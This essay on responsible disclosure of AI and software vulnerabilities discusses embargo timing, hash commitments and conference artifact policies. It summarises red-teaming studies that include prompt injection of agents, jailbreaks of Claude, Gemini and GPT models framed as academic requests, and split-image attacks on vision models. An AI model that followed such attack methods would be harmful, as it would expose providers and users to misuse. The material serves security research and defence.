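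Silvanovich argues against basing the deadline on severity, because attackers find serious flaws no more easily than minor ones. This is true, but the harm depends on what an attacker can do with a flaw as well as on the chance of rediscovery. Anthropic's two deadlines make sense for a maintainer who cannot repair everything at once. The disagreement has little effect on Project Zero's reports, because the team reports only serious flaws.

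OpenAI also expected models to find more flaws but drew the opposite conclusion. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) explains that the company left its own deadlines open-ended because many complex flaws may need more time and closer cooperation. It was published well before most of the evidence on duplicates appeared.

Whether the short deadlines help depends on how much faster vendors can work. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 flaws from the time when its 90-day rule allowed a 14-day grace period. Vendors repaired 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, and only 60 became public without a patch. Many of those vendors were large companies, however, and the figures do not show how many could have finished in 30 days.

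Open-source projects are having more trouble. A message archived by Openwall (2026) records that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share is uncertain because some reports were duplicates or false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered its totals after finding that many of the reports duplicated its own findings. But the backlog is far too large for these errors to explain all of it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day deadline.

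Researchers can disclose that they have found a flaw without publishing its details. Tim Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero discloses that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, but gives no technical details. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once the company releases the text. An academic can use the same method to prove an early discovery without hurrying to publish, as long as the hashed text includes enough random characters to prevent others from guessing it.

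### Whether to treat model-found bugs as public

Some maintainers would go further than shortening the deadline. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote that he was tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found with large language models (LLMs), because anyone else with the same tool could find the same flaw. His comment appeared on 28 April 2026 in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list for open-source developers.

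Jacob Bachmeyer agreed and said developers should consider such flaws "already publicly known". Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, replied that he increasingly did this himself. He thinks an attacker doesn't need a strong model, because someone determined can run a small one many times. So he fixes flaws as they arrive, leaves unnecessary details out of the public change notes, and releases the new version. Clemens Lang of Red Hat added that his team was getting reports of the same issue from several independent groups during the embargo.

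Stanley also gave reasons that have little to do with rediscovery. His projects received so many reports that handling them privately caused accidents, and some details leaked before fixes were ready. Overworked developers were putting embargoed reports into public LLM services for help with fixes. If the reports were public from the start, many more volunteers could help.

Greg Dahlman objected that model-found flaws differ in how much they cost to find. One person may have found a flaw with a small model on a home computer, while Anthropic may have spent tens of thousands of dollars finding another. He also doubted that dropping an embargo would get anything repaired, since developers would have the same work and more interruptions. He argued that models had improved faster at finding flaws than at writing secure code, so repairs would fall behind reports. Colleagues of Stanley made a similar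 point about cost, saying that someone with enough time and money can find any flaw.

They also thought that Stanley worried too much about embargoed reports entering a model's training data. New data took about six months to reach the public models, longer than his projects' maximum embargo of 90 days, and some business contracts bar the model's operator from training on customers' text. Stanley did not fully trust the delay or the contracts.

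A contributor using the sales address of a company called ROI AI warned that public reports show attackers how to exploit the software, and suggested first repairing flaws that had duplicate reports. Bachmeyer answered that duplicates could equally be a reason to drop the embargo, because secrecy slows the repair.

Bachmeyer's original claim is too strong. An attacker who must run a model, check its many false alarms and build an exploit has a harder task than one who can read a finished explanation. But the drawbacks of secrecy are a good reason to use fewer embargoes, and would be even if rediscovery were rare. Tarreau's practice seems the best compromise for flaws that a developer can repair within days. Stanley ended by advising his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary, but he did not abandon them.

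### What carries over to model APIs

Most of this argument concerns software that people install. Customers of a hosted model have no patch to install, so the 30 days that Anthropic allows after a patch would usually serve no purpose. Attackers also cannot compare old and new versions of code that stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can often switch off the affected feature within hours. These differences favour a shorter embargo for hosted models than for widely installed software.

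The case for publishing immediately is weaker, though. Stanley could hope for help from volunteers, but nobody outside a provider can repair its servers.

The rediscovery figures from source-code searches do not apply directly here, because outsiders can't read a provider's code and have to experiment with the service instead. Some protocol-level flaws take very little experimenting to find, since every customer gets the same documentation and error messages, and Green needed only about a week for his replays. Until somebody measures how often such flaws are rediscovered, a finder should assume that other people can find one within weeks or a few months.

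A provider also has a record of the requests people send, which the maker of installed software usually lacks. If the flaw lets one account load another's data, the provider can search its logs for accounts that have done so. The finder should ask for this search in the first report and again before agreeing to an extension. If the search finds nothing, that is reassuring only about the requests still in the logs.

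A quick repair on the server leaves three problems, the first of which is data that has already leaked. A password that an attacker has read stays dangerous until its owner changes it, and the owner won't change it without a warning. The provider should notify affected customers as soon as the repair works, even if the finder's paper is months away. If the service still accepts old files or encrypted blocks that could reveal secrets, the embargo on the method should last until it refuses them.

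Other providers may have the same flaw, as in Whisper Leak, where the known repairs took from August to October. If the finder publishes when the fastest company is ready, the other companies' customers are still at risk. But a company that never answers should not be able to delay publication indefinitely, so the finder needs to set one deadline for all the companies at the start.

Some repairs also require a redesign, and allowing more time for that is reasonable if the provider first blocks the most harmful use. With the encrypted reasoning blocks, for example, an account check would probably have been feasible in the 73 days between Green's post and the second team's paper.

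### Choosing and changing the date

Before reporting, the finder should write down how long the discovery took, what it cost, whether it required special access, and whether anyone has published a hint. It may also help to give an AI model the public documentation and some test accounts, without mentioning the flaw, and see how often the model finds it. The finder should do this only where the provider's rules allow automated testing, and run the model on a private machine so that no other company receives the details. If three runs out of ten find the flaw, it will not stay secret for long.

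An embargo of 30 days is a sensible starting point when a flaw affects one provider and a specific change on the server would fix it. If the flaw affects several providers or requires a redesign, 90 days is still defensible, provided the finder asks for temporary protection within the first 30. If attackers are already using the flaw, the customary seven days apply. The report should state when the embargo ends and which events would change that date, so that a later change does not look like a broken promise.

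| Event during the embargo | What the finder should do |
|---|---|
| The only affected provider repairs the flaw | Publish once tests support the repair and any leaked data is safe |
| Someone else reports the same flaw | Ask for a temporary block at once and propose a date one or two weeks away |
| Attackers start using it | Move to seven days from that discovery and urge the provider to warn customers |
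| Someone publishes a partial hint | Tell every affected provider the same day and reconsider the date |
| The provider is nearly finished | Allow one extension of about 14 days, with a written date for the repair |
| The redesign needs months | Extend only if the temporary protection works |
| The provider does not answer | Go to a coordinator after about 15 days and keep the original date |
| Someone publishes the full details | End the embargo |

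In the invented report about exported conversations, the finder wrote to the provider on 3 March and planned to publish on 1 June, 90 days later. The repair only requires one company to add a single check, so 2 April would have been a better date. Suppose the provider says on 20 March that a second researcher has reported the same flaw. The provider can disable the loading of exported files that day, which inconveniences customers but stops the attack. The finder can then keep the 2 April date. If the provider refuses to block anything and gives no repair date, the finder should propose 27 March.

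A duplicate report does not by itself justify publishing everything immediately. It shows that one other person found the flaw and chose to report it, but many attackers may still not know about it. The finder should also ask when the second report arrived and whether the other finder plans to publish, because if they choose different dates, the embargo effectively ends on the earlier one.

The decision is harder when a provider says the behaviour is not a vulnerability. Green took such a reply as permission to publish, which is reasonable because a company that plans no repair doesn't need time for one. But the triager may have misunderstood the report. The finder can reply with the strongest evidence of harm, announce a publication date a week away, and ask for a more senior reviewer. If the company still plans no repair, the only reason to wait for the original deadline is to protect customers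 of other providers that are working on repairs. The finder can also end the embargo without releasing a working exploit, since telling customers which feature to avoid may be enough at first.

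## Choosing what to publish and what to hold back

Once the embargo has a date, the finder has to decide what to include in the paper. A description of the flaw lets readers understand it, while working code also lets them use it to test or attack a service. The table compares four options, using the invented chat service that lets one account load a conversation exported from another.

| What the finder publishes | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | What outsiders can still test |
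|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once: explanation, script and logs | Any provider can run the script on its own service the same day | A working attack on every service that still has the flaw | The whole claim, while some service still has the flaw |
| An outline now and the script on a set date | A warning now and a test later | A hint until the date, then a working attack | Very little until the date |
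| An outline for the public, with the script and logs for reviewers and affected providers | Those providers get a test, and others have to ask | A hint, or the whole attack if someone leaks the restricted part | The reasoning, but not the original evidence |
| A full description and never any script | Enough to look for the flaw, though each provider must write its own test | Instructions that a competent programmer can follow | The claim, if they rebuild the script correctly |

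Full release is a good default for a protocol-level flaw that every affected provider has repaired, because the attack script no longer works against any of them. Full release also helps the makers of untested services. Five recent papers on AI systems each withhold something, and some of the stated reasons are more convincing than others.

### Holding details until a date or an event

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports 33 flaws in three systems through which AI agents find services and pay for them: Google's AP2, Fetch.AI's uAgents and CoralOS. Louck notified all three makers on 6 July 2026 and announced a 90-day embargo. A preprint dated 27 July leaves out the exploit code and the flaws' exact locations in the source code, both due for release on 4 October. Google's bounty programme for open-source software declined the AP2 reports because of the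 tier they fell into, and Louck separately filed three advisories on GitHub. The other two makers' responses were still pending.

The preprint holds back less than it may seem to. All three systems have public source code, and Louck names the type of each flaw and often the part of the program that contains it, so an attacker may only have to search one module and write an exploit. That still takes work, so the 69 days between preprint and release had some value for users, especially because ten of the eleven CoralOS findings were still present in a newer version.

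Outsiders could immediately test one part of the paper, an experiment on whether eight models obey a planted instruction. Louck released the prompts, and the 1,440 trials had cost 72 cents in total. Outsiders had to wait until October for the exploits.

It is unconfirmed whether the remaining material came out on time. In the introduction, Louck describes the benchmark dataset as already available, but in the disclosure section Louck promises to release it after the embargo. A 30 July copy of the dataset's page, *aip bench*, has a field that marks redacted code locations, so Louck seems to have published a redacted version first, which probably explains the difference. That copy is too early to show what happened on 4 October. A finder who announces a release date should post a note on the same page when the date arrives, even if the plan has changed, because readers otherwise cannot tell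 a late release from an abandoned one.

*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that sends software many varied inputs until something breaks. The researchers ran it on vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, and found 15 potential flaws. Developers had confirmed ten of them, and two had CVE numbers. The researchers release the fuzzer but withhold the request sequences that trigger particular flaws until disclosure is complete, rather than until a set date. Where possible, they will supply harmless test cases in place of those sequences.

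The developers' confirmations make up for much of what readers cannot test, since developers have little reason to confirm a flaw that does not exist. A harmless test case shows only that the fuzzer runs. Readers also cannot resolve small discrepancies, such as a summary table in which the number of reported flaws adds up to 13.

Releasing the fuzzer weakens the protection gained by withholding the exact sequence that triggers a crash. The fuzzer found one crash in SGLang after about two minutes on a single graphics processor, so someone who downloads it might find the same crash almost as quickly. The paper's appendix also describes the conditions behind that crash in detail, so withholding its exact sequence protects very little. Before releasing a search tool, a researcher should run it with only the public files and see which unfixed flaws it finds.

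### Giving reviewers and providers more than the public

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 ways in which systems built on language models act on their own interpretation of an input without checking it. The public gets the test protocol, the scoring rules, summary figures and cleaned-up prompts. Where a model had produced something close to working attack code, Schwarz replaced commands, file paths and the locations of passwords with placeholders but kept the order of the steps. The full transcripts go only to reviewers, under confidentiality, and to affected providers.

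This arrangement suits providers, who can use the original prompts to test a repair and retest it after later changes to the model. It is less useful to other researchers, because if they get a different success rate, the cause could be the cleaned-up prompt, a change to the model since Schwarz's tests in August and September 2025, or an error in the original study. Schwarz contacted the affected providers, but his disclosure statement does not report any replies.

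It is hard to explain why his restricted set includes the list of which model belongs to which provider, since the public paper names the models. Restricting information that readers already have protects nobody and makes the other restrictions look less carefully chosen.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. He released his code, logs and scores but withheld the attack prompts, which researchers can request from him. He did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, because the successful approaches, such as presenting a request as academic research, were already widely known.

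Owiredu-Ashley's decisions to withhold the prompts and not to report them to the companies are hard to reconcile. If the prompts are useful enough to attackers to withhold, they are also useful to the companies as tests, and he could have sent them in three e-mails. If they are too ordinary to report, withholding them achieves little. The paper also lists the model he trained to write attack prompts among its releases. Three of the four jailbreaks succeeded on the first attempt, so anyone with the hardware to run that model could probably produce similar prompts. He is right that a known technique needs no embargo, but a provider can still learn from a report of it.

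Schwarz and Owiredu-Ashley each work independently, so access to each one's restricted material depends on that person continuing to answer e-mail. A university archive could last longer. The paper should also explain who qualifies for access and who decides, since anyone can claim to be a researcher in an e-mail.

### Committing to evidence without showing it

A reader who cannot see the restricted files may wonder whether they existed when the paper came out, and whether the researcher has altered them since. A cryptographic commitment, the method behind the hashes that Anthropic publishes for its findings, can settle both questions later. It works like this:

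1. The researcher packs the files into one archive, *A*, and keeps it unchanged.
2. A computer generates a long random value, *r*, of 256 bits for example.
3. The researcher joins the two and hashes them with a function such as SHA-256: *c* = H(*r* ‖ *A*). The result is 64 characters long however large the archive is.
4. The researcher publishes *c* somewhere that fixes its date, such as a timestamping service or the paper itself.
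5. Later, the researcher reveals *A* and *r*. Anyone who has them can compute the hash again and compare it with *c*.

The random value *r* prevents readers from working out *A* by guessing. Suppose *A* contains only the sentence "Provider X loads exported conversations without checking their owner". Without *r*, a reader could hash that sentence with the name of each large provider and see which result matches. With *r* in front, the reader would also have to guess 256 random bits. A large archive of transcripts would be hard to guess even without *r*, but *r* takes almost no effort to add.

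The hash also prevents the researcher from swapping the archive, because the replacement would need the same SHA-256 hash as the original. Finding two archives with the same hash takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts with the best known general method, far more than any computer can make.

In practice, carelessness is a bigger danger. Repacking the same files usually produces a different hash, because the archive also stores details such as file dates. A researcher who loses the random value *r* can't reproduce the hash either. A researcher who may want to reveal one transcript and keep the rest secret should give each file its own random value and hash.

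A matching hash shows that this exact archive existed by the date of the timestamp, but not that the researcher's claim is true, because a researcher can make up transcripts and commit to them. A researcher can also commit to ten contradictory findings and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so readers should ask how many commitments the researcher made. The provider's own logs would be better evidence for the claim.

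Schwarz offers a hash commitment to the archive only to reviewers and affected providers, who can get the archive anyway. Printing the hash in the public paper would have revealed nothing about the contents and would let anyone check the archive against it if he later releases it. Louck provides SHA-256 hashes for all the result files.

### Whether withholding code protects anyone

Rashid and Dasu do not plan to release the attack code from *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), even after disclosure ends. They told OpenAI and Google about the attack, offered them the full technical details, and proposed to publish about 90 days later with the proceedings of CCS, a large computer security conference. Neither company had replied when Rashid and Dasu revised the paper. They also withheld 300 sexual and violent images because viewing them could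 be harmful, but released 75 less disturbing ones.

The paper describes its account of the attack as detailed enough for qualified researchers to rebuild it, but "intentionally kept non-operational". A qualified attacker can read the same equations, the title already contains the basic idea, and the simplest version of the attack needs no special software. Green's post on encrypted reasoning blocks gave less detail and still led to a working attack. If AI models can help attackers work out a flaw from its patch, as Silvanovich argues, a paper with equations and settings probably helps them even more.

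Withholding code therefore cannot keep an attack secret, but it may still reduce the harm, because many people who would run a finished tool would never build one. Rashid and Dasu report that GPT-5.5, released after the models in their main tests, has an input filter that blocks the simplest version of their attack but not the strongest. The strongest version is also the hardest to rebuild, because the attacker must first train a model for it. So the code Rashid and Dasu withhold would be most useful to attackers where the simplest version fails.

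How much harm withholding the code prevents depends on how the harm grows with the number of attackers. Suppose 1,000 people would use a ready-made tool, but only 20 of them could and would rebuild it. If each attacker does about the same amount of harm, for instance by generating material for fraud, withholding the code prevents about 98% of it. If one attacker can do nearly all the harm, withholding the code only delays it until the fastest of the 20 has rebuilt the tool. The encrypted reasoning blocks were an example of the second case, because one person could have downloaded the public logs and read every secret in them.

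Withholding therefore makes most sense for jailbreaks that many people would want to use and that no single fix will stop. It makes less sense for protocol-level flaws, which often take only a short script to exploit. These flaws can usually be fixed, so the finder can wait for the fix and then publish everything.

When researchers withhold an attack, nobody else can run the same test. Rashid and Dasu retrained one open model to resist their strongest attack and report that the attack's success rate fell from 55.7% to 45.0%. An outsider who rebuilds the attack and gets 20% cannot tell whether the retraining works better than reported or the rebuilt attack is weaker than the original. A provider that writes its own version of the attack has the same problem, and could wrongly conclude from a weak test that its model is safe.

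Providers should therefore get the code even if the public never does. Rashid and Dasu offered OpenAI and Google the details, but other companies whose models read images may have the same weakness. The paper could list a contact and invite any provider to request the code. If a provider receives the code and does nothing, the researcher can increase the pressure by publishing more test results without releasing the code.

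A harmless test is sometimes possible, but less often for protocol-level flaws. In the invented example, a script that checks whether a service loads another account's file already contains most of the attack. Made-up data makes the script safe to run, but an attacker can replace that data with a stolen file. Until the flaw is repaired, the script should go only to the provider and the coordinator.

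### What conferences expect

Researchers who withhold material may have to justify doing so to a conference. USENIX, an association that runs one of the main academic security conferences, required authors at its 2026 conference to make their artifacts available during review or explain in an appendix why they could not. In its call for artifacts, USENIX accepted ethical concerns as a possible reason and gave the example of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. Authors could withhold only the sensitive part and had to share everything else publicly and permanently. According to the conference's artifact website, organisers will reject a paper that breaks the policy, even if they have already conditionally accepted it (secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*).

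Rashid and Dasu's explanation would probably be acceptable under that wording, since they list each withheld item with a reason. They rely on a similar exception in what is probably the CCS open science policy. Sharing prompts only on request, as Owiredu-Ashley does, would probably not count as public and permanent sharing, so an author would have to justify withholding them.

Review during an embargo also means more people could leak an exploit. An author can use the exception here too, by giving reviewers redacted logs and explaining when the script will follow.

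A conference may also publish a paper before the provider has fixed the flaw. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors could ask for their paper to stay unpublished until the conference opened on 12 August, when all such papers would be released together. They could not withdraw a paper once the period for answering reviewers had begun. If a provider then needed until September, the researcher could not delay the paper further or withdraw it. The safest course is to agree on a date with the provider before submitting, and to write the paper so that it still makes sense without the most sensitive details.

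For 2027, USENIX will ask reviewers to assess the ethics of both the research and its implications, and it may reject papers on ethical grounds. An author can therefore get into trouble for releasing too much as well as too little. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* suggests that companies also use the method behind such rules and list everyone a disclosure could affect. For a flaw in a widely used software library, the list would include the company's own customers, the library's developers, the wider open-source community, and attackers who might misuse the details. Rashid and Dasu included themselves on their list because they had to look at disturbing images.

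Such a list helps only if it leads to a specific decision about each file. For the script in the invented example, the appendix could state that it would let strangers read stolen conversations, that the provider and the reviewers can have it now, and that everyone else will get it once the service rejects files from other accounts.

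## Preparing an artifact and having it evaluated

If a finder waits for the repair before publishing, the service no longer behaves as the paper describes. Conference committees still run the code and check the data and logs behind such papers, but they can confirm only what the finder recorded before the repair or can recreate on an ordinary computer.

### From submission to badge

USENIX Security examined artifacts up to three times in 2026. The paper's reviewers saw them first, through an anonymous link, because reviewers must not learn who wrote a paper. Request logs are a risk at this stage because they may contain the name of the account or university that paid for the API.

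In the second of that year's two review cycles, the conference notified authors on 14 May. Most of those with an accepted paper had a week to put their files in a permanent archive such as Zenodo and submit the link. USENIX did not accept GitHub or personal websites. The artifact evaluation committee checked that everything promised in the paper was publicly available and matched what the reviewers had seen. It announced its decisions on 9 June, two days before final papers were due. According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, a paper could lose its acceptance solely because its files were submitted late.

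Having the committee run the code was optional. Authors who wanted this had until 18 June to submit an appendix of about three pages listing the hardware and software needed, the paper's main claims, and the steps for reproducing each claim. At least two committee members reviewed each artifact. They knew the authors' names but remained anonymous themselves. From 26 June to 22 July, reviewers and authors could exchange messages, and authors could fix problems as they came up. If an artifact still did not work, the only consequence was that it did not receive a badge, because the paper was already final.

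Authors can supply a container such as a Docker image, a live website, or remote access to their own hardware. Committee members must keep everything confidential and may not keep copies. USENIX accepts exploits under embargo on those terms if the authors tell the organisers beforehand. Authors can also restrict access to a sensitive file in the archive. They must clearly flag any code that is destructive by design. An author who hosts a demonstration on a personal server should switch off its visitor log, because it could reveal the anonymous evaluators' identities.

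Rules differ between conferences. NDSS, another large security conference, leaves artifact evaluation optional. ACM CCS requires every paper submitted in 2026 to include an "Open Science" appendix that lists the artifacts.

### What each badge certifies

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the papers of many computing conferences, defines five badges in *Artifact Review and Badging*. USENIX Security uses three, which it describes in the 2025 edition of *Badges*.

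| Badge | What it certifies under ACM's rules | At USENIX Security |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | Relevant files are in a permanent public archive. They may be incomplete, and nobody need have run them | Everything listed in the paper's open-science section is in the archive. The files may still not work |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Reviewers found the files documented, relevant to the paper, as complete as possible and able to run. The files need not be public | Much the same |
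| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The files are functional, and their documentation and structure make it easy for others to adapt them | No such badge |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' files | The committee obtained the main results with the authors' files |
| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' files | No such badge |

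Both results badges require the new results to agree with the original ones within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. The numbers need not be identical, but any differences must leave the main claims intact.

ACM swapped the last two names in 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that badges issued up to 14 May of that year use the old definitions, under which "reproduced" meant that others had obtained the results without using the authors' files. ACM did not change the badges on papers it had already published, so a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2019 certifies more than the same badge from 2026.

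The study of AI companies' reporting policies by Piao and colleagues has only the first badge, "Artifacts Available", in a June copy of secartifacts' *Results* page for USENIX Security 2026. The badge means that anyone can download the study's files, but not that the committee recomputed the share of companies without a reporting channel (36%).

"Results Replicated" requires a second team to reproduce the result with its own code, so a committee that works from the authors' files cannot award it. If the flaw is in a single hosted service, the second team would have to finish before it is fixed. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* invites papers that replicate earlier work, including those that investigate why a result does not replicate.

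No badge certifies that the experiment was well designed. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that rerunning code often misses design flaws. For example, a detector tested on data in which half the traffic is malicious will raise far more false alarms in a real network, where almost no traffic is malicious. The committee can rerun the test and get the same misleading score. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examines methodological problems in security research on language models, but it deliberately does not say which paper has which problem, so readers still have to judge each paper's design themselves.

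### How often outsiders can rerun published work

For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They recorded whether each paper's method, data and experiments were available, then downloaded the artifacts and tried to run them. Heye and colleagues, who reuse the study's data, say the work took more than eight person-years.

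Only 298 of the 744 papers (40%) had artifacts, and about 57% of those included setup instructions. The team got 46% of the artifacts to run, and 20% reproduced the paper's results. If that 20% is a share of all 298 artifacts, outsiders could reproduce about 60 of the 744 papers (8%) from public files.

Most of those papers appeared before artifact evaluation was common. According to slides from the Florida Institute for Cybersecurity Research (2024), USENIX Security introduced it in 2020, and two of the other three conferences followed in 2023 and 2025. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how many papers had artifacts after evaluation committees began work. But artifacts that had passed evaluation ran more often than others, perhaps partly because authors with working code are more willing to submit it.

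The website secartifacts publishes newer figures for several conferences. The USENIX figures cover only the first review cycle and come from a count of its paper-by-paper list.

| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDSS 2025 | 61 | 59 | 45 |
| NDSS 2026 | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026 | 56 | 46 | 37 |
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | about 150 | about 50 | about 45 |

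These shares depend on which badges authors choose to apply for, so they are not success rates. At NDSS 2025, 45 of 63 evaluated artifacts (71%) earned the reproduced badge, but according to secartifacts that was 90% of the artifacts whose authors had applied for it. The share at USENIX Security is probably low for the same reason. The conference requires nearly every author to submit files for the first badge, and most don't apply for the others.

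A badge also describes an artifact only as it was when evaluated. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to use 97 artifacts with their conference's highest badge, some of them from 2020, generally spending no more than an hour on each and not contacting the authors. Twelve artifacts were missing or incomplete, 23 needed hardware or software that is hard to get, and 19 did not run within the hour. The other 43 worked, but Ballon (2026) reports in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* that only 23 of those took less than ten minutes of active effort. Three artifacts that had worked were unusable four months later. A more patient researcher could probably have got some of the failed artifacts working, and the study did not test whether the papers' claims were true.

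AI models can do some of this work. Heye and colleagues gave a model the paper, the code and a command line inside an isolated container, and let it respond to error messages until the artifact ran or the model could find no further fix. The model set up 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. The researchers' full set of tools correctly judged whether a paper was reproducible in just over 72% of cases. A conference that rejected artifacts on that basis would make too many mistakes, but the method is useful to authors. They can have an AI agent follow their instructions on a clean machine that holds no real passwords, and see where it gets stuck.

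### Why hosted services make reruns difficult

Coordinated disclosure leads the provider to repair the flaw before evaluators can test the attack. USENIX expects authors to report a flaw as soon as they discover it, and may reject a paper if they have not done so by submission and give no convincing reason. Papers for the second cycle of 2026 were due on 5 February. Even if a finder reported the flaw only that day, a 90-day embargo would have ended on 6 May, seven weeks before the evaluators could start writing to authors. By then a cooperative provider would have repaired the flaw, and the attack script would return the same error as if the attack had never worked.

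The provider may also have retired the model, as OpenAI did with ada and babbage. A newer model is often good enough for testing a protocol flaw, because the fault is in the server's rules. If the attack exploits the model's learned behaviour, however, rerunning it on a newer model tests a different system.

Some experiments also cost too much to repeat. Louck's trials of a planted instruction cost less than a dollar, but attacks on agents are far more expensive because every request resends the whole conversation. A study that runs 50 sessions on each of eight models, with 30 requests per session and an average of 20,000 tokens per request, would use 240 million tokens, or $720 at $3 per million. Few volunteers will pay that, and an author who lends them an account has to trust them with it.

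Evaluators who repeat an attack on a live service could also breach the provider's terms of service. USENIX tells authors who test live services to consider the cost to the provider and the effect on other customers, keep experiments small, and assess the risks before breaking any terms. Evaluators take the same risks, including losing an account, and the provider's permission for the original research may not cover them. An artifact should therefore never require evaluators to attack a live service.

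### An artifact for a repaired flaw

The invented chat service that lets one account load a conversation exported from another makes a good example. Suppose the provider has since added the missing ownership check. The finder can write a mock server, a small program that imitates the export and load functions on the evaluator's own computer. When account A exports a conversation, the mock server adds a signature:

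*s* = MAC(*k*, owner ‖ conversation)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without the secret key *k*. When someone loads the file, the faulty version of the server recomputes *s* and accepts the file if the two values match. The corrected version also compares the owner named in the file with the account that is loading it. A test script tries four things on both versions.

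| What the script does | Faulty version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| A loads A's file | Accepts | Accepts |
| B loads A's file | Accepts | Rejects |
| A changes one character of the conversation and loads the file | Rejects | Rejects |
| B replaces A's name in the file with B's and loads it | Rejects | Rejects |

The two versions differ only when B loads A's unaltered file, so the missing check allows the attack. The test in which A loads A's own file would expose a false repair that rejects everything. The test with the replaced name matters to other providers that copy the repair, because if their signature does not cover the owner's name, an attacker can edit the name and get past the new check.

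The mock server is weak evidence about the provider because the finder wrote both the server and the attack. Other parts of the artifact have to support the other claims. The times in the table are illustrative, and evaluators pay no API fees for anything listed there.

| Part of the artifact | Claim it supports | What it leaves open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock server in both versions | A missing ownership check allows the attack, and adding the check stops it | Whether the provider's server worked this way | 2 minutes |
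| Request logs from 3 March | The service revealed the secret number in 20 of 20 attempts, and in 0 of 20 without the file | Whether the logs are genuine | 1 minute |
| Request logs from after the repair | The same script failed on that date | Whether a variation would succeed | 1 minute |
| Open-weight model connected to the mock server | A model can repeat a secret from a loaded conversation | How often the provider's model does so | 20 minutes with a graphics card |
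| Analysis scripts | The paper's figures follow from the logs | How the finder collected the logs | 1 minute |

A hash of the logs published in March would show that they existed by then, and the provider could check the logs against its own records. The best addition is a message from the provider confirming the flaw, if the provider allows the finder to include it.

For its functional badge, ACM asks authors to supply substitutes for proprietary data they cannot share, which supports using an open-weight model as a stand-in. The finder should include the model file's hash and all settings, so that evaluators use the same version. In this example nearly any model will do, because it only has to answer a question about a conversation it has been given. The attack on encrypted reasoning blocks, however, depended on whether a provider's cheaper model would write out hidden reasoning. That is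 largely determined by the provider's training, so an open model that writes out hidden reasoning shows only that such an attack is possible.

This artifact could earn the functional badge, but whether it could also earn the reproduced badge depends on how the appendix words the claims. Evaluators can confirm that the logs of 3 March contain 20 successes in 20 attempts and that a server without an ownership check behaves the same way, but they cannot confirm that "the service accepts files from other accounts", because it no longer does. ACM's comments on studies of human subjects offer a useful precedent, as they allow evaluators to inspect the protocol and reanalyse the collected data without repeating the study. A repaired service is similar, since nobody can collect data on its past behaviour again. A committee might still disagree, so applicants may want to ask the organisers first.

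According to the checklists in secartifacts' *Tips*, authors should give the exact command that reproduces each claim and the approximate time and disk space it needs. They should also explain their scripts, because a script that simply prints "20 of 20" would produce the correct output too. Most important, they should follow their own instructions on a clean machine, since some artifacts miss badges only because nobody had tried this.

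### How close a rerun has to be

The mock server should give exactly the same output every time. The success rate of an attack on a model's behaviour will vary, so the appendix has to specify how much variation is acceptable.

Suppose an attack on an open-weight model succeeded in 35 of 50 trials, and the evaluators run another 50. Chance affects both counts, so if the true rate is 70%, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 50 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6 successes. The evaluators' count will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the original, between 26 and 44 successes, about 95% of the time.

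The 95% confidence interval from the original trials, 56% to 81% (28 to 40 successes), is too narrow for judging a rerun because it allows for chance in the first 50 trials but not in the second 50. About one rerun in six would fall outside it even if nothing had changed.

The wider range has a drawback too. A count of 26 is only 52%, which is weak support for a paper's claim that the attack works "about 70% of the time". An author who needs a precise rate should plan for more trials. With 200 in each set, the range narrows to about nine percentage points on either side of 70%. If the main claim is only that the attack works more often than a simpler one, evaluators should run both and compare them, because a change in software or hardware may raise or lower both rates together.

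### Cleaning the logs

Request logs contain far more than the analysis needs. They can include access keys, cookies, file paths with somebody's name in them, and any text an agent read. A cleaning script should copy the necessary fields into a new file instead of deleting dangerous ones from the old file, so that any field the finder overlooked stays out of the release. For the exported conversation, the necessary fields are the time, the request identifier, a label for the account, the question and the answer.

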